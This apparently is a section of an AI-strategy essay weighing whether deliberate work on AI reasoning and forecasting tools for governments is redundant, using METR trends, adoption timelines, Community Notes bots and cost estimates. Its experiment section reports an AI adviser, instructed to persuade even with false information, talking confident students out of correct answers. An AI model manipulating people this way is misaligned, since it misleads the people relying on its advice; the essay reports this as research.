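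But GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather, which the European centre had produced with its own model and data assimilation. GraphCast could partly replace the centre's forecasting model, but not the measurements or the record, which were needed to train it and to show that it was better. Nobody has kept such a record of policy advice and its results, so a company that wanted to repeat GraphCast's success on AI licensing would first have to collect one.

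## Is arriving just in time too late?

Weather services could take ten years to install a better method because they made forecasts every day and could still use it on later ones. A government deciding whether to halt a training run may get only one chance. The redundancy objection's fourth premise is that the government will have good reasoning tools by the time it has to decide.

### From ability to use

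Four things have to happen, and the premise depends on their dates:

1. **Ability.** Models can give good enough advice.
2. **Tool.** Somebody has turned that ability into something a ministry or a board can use.
3. **Reliance.** Decision-makers trust the tool and act on it.
4. **Decision.** The choice has to be made.

Reliance has to come before the decision. Most of the evidence for the objection, such as forecasting scores, is about ability.

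Faster AI progress means that AI can do the reasoning sooner, but also that the decision comes sooner. It also makes the tool quicker to build, since AI agents can do much of that work. It does much less to speed up officials' reliance on the tool, because they still have to try it out, get permission to use it and learn when to believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps take eight months, and that everything AI drives then starts to happen twice as fast.

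| Months from now | Current pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 12 | 6 |
| Tool | 15 | 7.5 |
| Reliance | 23 | 15.5 |
| Decision | 24 | 12 |

At the current pace, officials start relying on the tool a month before they need it. At double the pace, they start three and a half months too late, even though the models are ready six months sooner. With these numbers, a speed-up of 12.5 per cent eliminates the one-month margin.

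*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the problem by squeezing the events of the past century into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. People don't speed up along with technology, so it would be like living through the century at its normal pace but awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

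Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the delay may have been because the agency has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A better AI model would not have shortened the notice period.

### How near is crunch time?

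The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

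At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. General assistants trail specialised forecasters by roughly six months, which makes little difference to their accuracy on short-range questions. But a ministry that gets models six months after their developer does would be using one with a time horizon of about 8.5 hours when the developer has one with a time horizon of 27 hours.

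The trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would put the six-month growth factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons, however, could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A horizon 3.2 times as long also doesn't mean 3.2 times as much ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

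A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually have answers that software can score. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its November update included some tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

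This counts against the fourth premise. Programming ability brings crunch time closer because it helps automate AI research, but a board deciding whether to pause needs good judgment from its advisers.

The companies expect to automate AI research soon. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could do the work of a research intern. By this it meant well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. If the current trend continued until then, time horizons would grow about 18-fold, from 27 hours to roughly 12 working weeks.

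OpenAI's measurements point the same way as the target, which isn't itself a forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel with the same main title, estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents were far better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users (25 per cent). People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and reasoning tools would have to inform those decisions.

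AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. So the double pace in the table above isn't far-fetched. However, outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

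Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that crunch time is further away than these trends suggest. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time on METR's scale with the length implied by data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The best models of September should have managed tasks of almost 27 hours on METR's scale, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

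Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Employees sometimes give agents tasks that no one could complete, and real work depends on background knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks leave out. But METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work, so Naam is probably right that its time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in an office. If so, decision-makers have more time to adopt the tools, and the fourth premise becomes more plausible. Still, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled in seven months, so it would be unwise to count on many extra years.

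### What a few months are worth

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up helpful AI applications, even by a few months, because that could change which of two abilities comes first. One of their examples is AI that greatly improves information security. It may prevent the theft of a model that would be disastrous in the wrong hands if companies have it before they train that model, but getting it three months after the theft would be too late. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that coming first isn't enough, because people also need time to build protective systems on top of the new ability.

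Suppose a tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it. Bringing the tool forward by three months changes which comes first only if the tool would otherwise have arrived in the three months after the danger. The chance of that is 3 in 24, or one in eight. If the range is five years either way, the chance is one in 40.

The argument for deliberate work on reasoning tools is therefore strongest when people expect the tools to be ready just as crunch time begins, because getting them a few months sooner would then help most. An objector who thinks this work is unnecessary has to show that the tools will arrive comfortably early without it.

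The value of a few months also depends on how gradual progress is. If it is gradual, a government might make one important decision about AI each month for two years. A tool that arrived three months late would miss three decisions but could help with the other 21, and officials would learn from the first of those how far to trust it. There would also be a period when models were good enough to give useful advice but not yet capable of causing the worst harm.

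After a sudden jump, all of those decisions might fall within a few weeks, in which case a tool that arrived three months late would miss them all. Nobody would have time to build or test anything with the new models, so the government would have to use whatever it already relied on. Waiting is therefore much safer if progress is gradual. A large enough jump would also weaken the case for early work, because tools built on the older models might be of little use for understanding the new ones.

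Evidence that crunch time is near doesn't show whether it will come suddenly. Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). So far, more research labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't held it back. That rules out the strictest theories of such bottlenecks, but Davidson thinks computing power could become a limit later.

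Delaying the decision would help as much as relying on the tools sooner. A six-week pause like Anthropic's gives a board six more weeks to test its tools. Over those weeks, time horizons would grow by about 30 per cent on the current trend. But unless rivals wait too, the pause delays only decisions about that company's own model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that anybody can speed up a helpful application on their own, while delaying a harmful one more often requires agreement.

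### Which problems can wait for better AI?

The best argument for waiting is that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. If superintelligent AI turns out to be misaligned, the argument goes, it will take over, and earlier work on other problems will have been wasted. If it is aligned, it can solve those problems better than anyone could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this argument, which applies to far more than reasoning tools, and then explain where they think it fails.

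They accept that this is often right. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today can help only the patients who need them before then, because AI's later discoveries will far exceed the earlier work. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because the problems it raises will probably come late. If agents could write a forecasting scaffold in an afternoon in 2028, building it now seems useful only to people who need its forecasts before then.

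MacAskill and Moorhouse give several conditions under which a problem can't wait:

- **The problem comes before the AI that could solve it.** A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. Superintelligence couldn't then restore the balance of power, because that group would control it.
- **The opportunity to act closes early.** Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and may negotiate a major agreement on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
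- **The solution takes years.** Treaties need long negotiations, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so the people in charge during crunch time may already be in office.
- **A bargain is possible only while nobody knows who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of everything. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to share.

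By these conditions, advice on how to divide up distant galaxies can wait, but advice on whether to pause a training run next spring can't, because that decision will come before any superintelligent adviser does. Advice on whether to leave a problem to later AI can't wait either, because somebody has to judge whether that AI deserves the responsibility without relying on its assurance alone.

Early work can also determine who gets AI advice and when. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in March 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Procurement rules and worries about confidential data can keep a tool out of a ministry long after the public has it. Leaders may also dislike the advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

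### Does experience teach people when to rely on AI?

More than a billion people already use AI, and a director who wants its opinion on a pause can open an app during the meeting. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will use the tools, and it suggests that reliance could begin immediately. But the premise also requires people to rely on the tools only where that is warranted, and a good track record takes calendar time to build.

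*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this from experience. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Some students were told the correct answer after each conversation, and others were never told.

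In the third of the four experiments, the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. This is how often it talked students out of the right one:

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students had learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
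| Students had not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more wary of the bad adviser. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance.) In an earlier experiment without feedback, students sensed that the bad adviser made more mistakes and said so in a survey afterwards, but they had still followed its advice as often as other students followed the good adviser's.

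Trust in the AI began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, which used paid volunteers instead of students, people changed their minds to agree with the AI in 83 per cent of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers.

These were short conversations about puzzles, and the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as it could, even if that meant using false information. Directors with a week to decide and a company at stake would probably check more carefully. But strategic advice is much more like the condition without feedback. Its results come late and have many causes, so a director could consult an assistant about strategy for two years and learn almost nothing about when to believe it.

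The experiment also suggests that a good record can earn undeserved trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that an AI system could earn trust on questions with clear answers, and that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to check. The adviser in the experiment earned trust this way, then talked 67 per cent of the students out of a correct answer they had been confident about. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections could win the same undeserved trust when it predicts whether rivals will join a pause.

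### Which tool gets there first?

If people trust tools this easily, they may come to trust a poor one. Forethought worries about this, but still favours getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet. Early use makes people familiar with the tools and exposes faults that developers can fix. It also doubts that holding back would stop a bad tool from becoming entrenched, since some tool will be first anyway. If the people most worried about misplaced trust hold back, people who are less worried about it will build that first tool.

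That reasoning is sound as long as the early tool is better than whatever people would otherwise have used, and its makers don't discourage comparison with later ones. It also applies to general assistants, which nobody designed for serious decisions but which already have the advantage of being first. If a much better adviser appeared a month before a government had to decide on a halt, it would have to replace an assistant that ministers had consulted for years, mostly without finding out how often it was wrong.

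## Can deliberate effort change the outcome?

A charity that wants ministers to have a better adviser before they decide on a halt could pay a team to start building one now. The redundancy objection's fifth premise is that this wouldn't make the adviser available much sooner. That could be true even if the tools will be late, because other people's reactions and later technology can cancel out the team's work.

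### How effort goes to waste

Deliberate effort sometimes adds little because a company was about to build the same tool anyway. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes "ambient superforecasting", which would let anyone type in a question, as they would on a search engine, and get a forecast as good as a superforecaster's. Five months later, FutureSearch was selling something quite similar for $8. A charity that had started building one from scratch in February would have gained little.

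Deliberate effort can also lead a company to drop its own work. Suppose a start-up plans to sell briefings to ministries but gives up when a charity offers them free, and its investors fund marketing software instead. The total effort on briefings may then be about the same as before, and Forethought points out that the charity has to sustain its effort to keep the total any higher.

Finally, new technology can make the work irrelevant or very easy to repeat. Two reasons to expect this are the bitter lesson and agents that can rebuild a scaffold in an afternoon.

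Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept all this but think effort can still matter. A short-lived gain can be important if it comes at a crucial time, and a gain can last longer if it leads to others. On Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob gave the example of a better forecasting tool that produces useful data early, which helps people automate forecasting research sooner. The first tool may be obsolete by then, but its replacement also arrives earlier.

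Vaintrob also argued that models often have an ability months before anyone turns it into a usable product, because few people are building applications compared with the opportunities. AI agents now do much of that building, so the delay has probably shortened.

The choice of project affects how much effort is wasted. Forethought recommends work that companies have little reason to do, work that is slow to automate because it involves people, and good datasets, which should outlast a scaffold made for one model. It also suggests showing that a tool is valuable so that companies invest more in it. Vaintrob mentions promising in advance to pay whoever gets many people to use a fact-checker. Such a prize attracts competitors, whom a free finished product may drive away.

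### A worked estimate

Suppose 24 important decisions about AI come up over the next 24 months, one each month. A charity's project would make a tool available six months earlier, in time for six more of these decisions. But a start-up drops similar work in response, which cuts the gain to three months. The project then lets the tool help with three more decisions, or one in eight of the total.

| What happens | Decisions that gain the tool's help |
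|---|---|
| No private work disappears | 6 |
| Lost private work halves the lead | 3 |
| A general model also catches up two months early | 1 |
| Half the decisions fall in one quarter, and the three-month lead covers it | 12 |
| Half the decisions fall in one quarter, and the three-month lead misses it | About 1.7 |

If the busy quarter is equally likely to be any of the eight, bunching makes the result far less predictable, but the project still helps with three decisions on average. It does better only if the team has some idea when the busy quarter will come. A team that could double its chance of covering that quarter, from one in eight to one in four, would help with about 4.3 decisions on average. These averages count every decision equally, though decisions made in a crisis probably matter more.

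The lead can also shrink or disappear if people need time to get used to the tool. Suppose a separate product is released three months before the same ability reaches an assistant that ministers already use. If ministers need two months to get used to the new product but could use the updated assistant immediately, the product puts them only one month ahead.

Helping with a decision also doesn't always change it. If the tool improves the outcome of one in ten decisions it helps with, then helping with three improves 0.3 on average, and a $1 million project would spend about $3.3 million per improved decision. That is very cheap for a decision about whether to halt a dangerous training run, but expensive for one about how to word a reporting form.

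### What the projects have produced

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in 2025 on pilot tools for reasoning and coordination. According to a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, several projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support, but it is uncertain whether there will be more fellowships. Nobody has published figures on how many people use the tools or whether their users make better decisions.

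Forethought's design sketches cover 19 technologies, from tools that flag misleading rhetoric to automated negotiators. They are meant to help people imagine such tools and to encourage builders, so the best measure of their effect would be how many projects exist because of them. Nobody has published that number. The best available evidence is readers' comments on an online forum, where *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) presented five of the sketches. One reader was working on a browser extension that would add community-written corrections to any web page. Another replied that people had built such things many times and that browser extensions hardly ever catch on. A third suggested building the tools into AI assistants, which would partly avoid this problem.

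Open Philanthropy invited proposals until February 2026 for grants of $100,000 to $1 million, lasting six months to two years. It has not published results, and many of the projects would still be under way. Part of the money was for AI forecasters that would ideally approach or exceed human performance. By July, several AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, so a grantee who started in the spring had only a few months to reach that level before them. A two-year grant that started then would end in about spring 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The rest of the money was for work on sound reasoning, including tests of whether models are truthful and consistent. These tests should stay useful for longer, because every new model needs testing.

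Public forecasting benchmarks have the clearest record of use. Hobbyists, start-ups and large AI companies all enter them. The benchmarks have also made it possible to test the redundancy objection. But nobody has estimated how much sooner good AI forecasters arrived because of them. Without the benchmarks, developers could still have compared their systems using prediction markets.

### Fact-checks on X

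Community Notes shows both what a funded project can achieve and how quickly others can overtake it. Users of the social network X write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate them. X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other in the past find it helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, but people still rate them.

nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes a bot built with money from the Future of Life Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. When enough users ask for a note on a post, the bot searches the web, drafts a correction and checks that the page it cites supports it. It then filters out notes on jokes and notes that mostly agree with the post. It wrote the first AI note that raters approved, and within three weeks people had seen its notes more than 700,000 times.

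nathanpmyoung doubts that the team would have done this without the funding. That is good evidence that the money produced the bot, but not that X would have lacked AI notes without it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that by early November eight bots were writing 5 to 10 per cent of the notes that the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of them. If the funded bot brought AI notes forward by a month, it gained about a million views at its early rate. Each view is a chance to correct someone's belief, and many will have changed nothing.

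The notes themselves seem to be good. Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) built a different bot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

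X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13 per cent compared with 18. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, since X let bots write only after enough users had flagged a post, and late notes get fewer ratings. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found the opposite pattern in display rates. Over the seven months to March 2026, X displayed 18.0 per cent of all AI notes and 8.9 per cent of all human ones. But AI and human writers wrote about different posts, so the AI writers may have had easier ones.

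R Street, an American think tank, also found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while the bots' output grew. So by March there was no sign that volunteers were giving up because AI was doing the work. Indicator argues that bots are now replacing volunteers, but the bots' share of displayed notes could rise even if people wrote as many notes as before.

Indicator describes the bots' makers as mostly hobbyists and researchers, so market forces alone don't explain the growth after the first bot. Any one of the bots was probably easy to replace, but if all their makers had waited for somebody else, there would have been no AI notes. X's decision to let bots take part was much harder to replace. A charity might therefore achieve more by persuading a platform to open up to bots than by paying for another bot.

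### What acceleration could cost

Work on reasoning tools could speed up general AI progress and bring crunch time closer. Forethought thinks the effect would be very small for something like a negotiation tool, which could shorten timelines only by adding to excitement and investment in AI, and might lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Tools that automate research are riskier, because progress in one field can spill over into others. An AI system trained to judge which experiments are worth running would be useful to a ministry's scientists, but also to a company trying to automate AI research.

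Forethought answers by weighing the lost time against the tool's benefits. Suppose a project brings a tool forward by three months and crunch time forward by a week. The tool still arrives nearly three months earlier relative to crunch time, but everyone working on security, alignment or a treaty loses a week. The project is worthwhile only if the tool's help is worth more than that week.

Better tools also help people with bad aims. Forethought warns that tools for forecasting and strategic analysis could help such people at least as much as they help the rest of society. Someone could use these tools to plan a fraud or a seizure of power. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users could also outmanoeuvre everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could lead to extortion by making threats more believable.

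Forethought replies that the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them, because people who can all get a similar analysis are harder to mislead. Its best guess is that building them will help overall, but it says people should revisit this judgement. Wide access would solve only part of the problem, since a hedge fund could run the same forecaster a thousand times as often as a citizen could. Forethought therefore also wants people to be able to audit the tools, and suggests that organisations with good motives but little money concentrate on testing them in public.

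Waiting has risks too. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, which Forethought thinks responsible groups are more likely to have. Once AI can do the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which anyone with money can buy.

Even a well-meant tool can mislead people before anyone corrects it. In October 2025, one of X's bots drafted a note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, so the safeguard worked as designed, but CJR reports that screenshots of the draft spread anyway and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. The bot eventually acknowledged the error.

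If premise 5 is true, these harms shrink along with the benefits. A project that can't make a good forecaster arrive sooner can't do much to speed up a manipulator's forecaster either, so a critic can't consistently call the same project both redundant and a dangerous acceleration. But the project uses up the time of the people who work on it whether or not it changes anything.

Work on these applications could draw many people away from safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want about 30 per cent of people in the existential-risk field to make the applications a focus now, and think more than half could reasonably do related work once the applications become important. They argue that people doing this work can direct far more AI labour than they could supply themselves. They also think many people can do it in parallel, whereas political work often means competing for a few positions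 of influence. Not everyone who moved would be leaving safety research, because the applications include automating that research and improving information security.

How much safety research this effort displaces depends on what each person would otherwise have done. Hobbyists already build some of the best forecasting bots, so an experienced alignment researcher who leaves to build another one would probably do more good by staying in research. A former civil servant who knows how ministries buy software gives up much less safety research by working on adoption, and few hobbyists have that knowledge.
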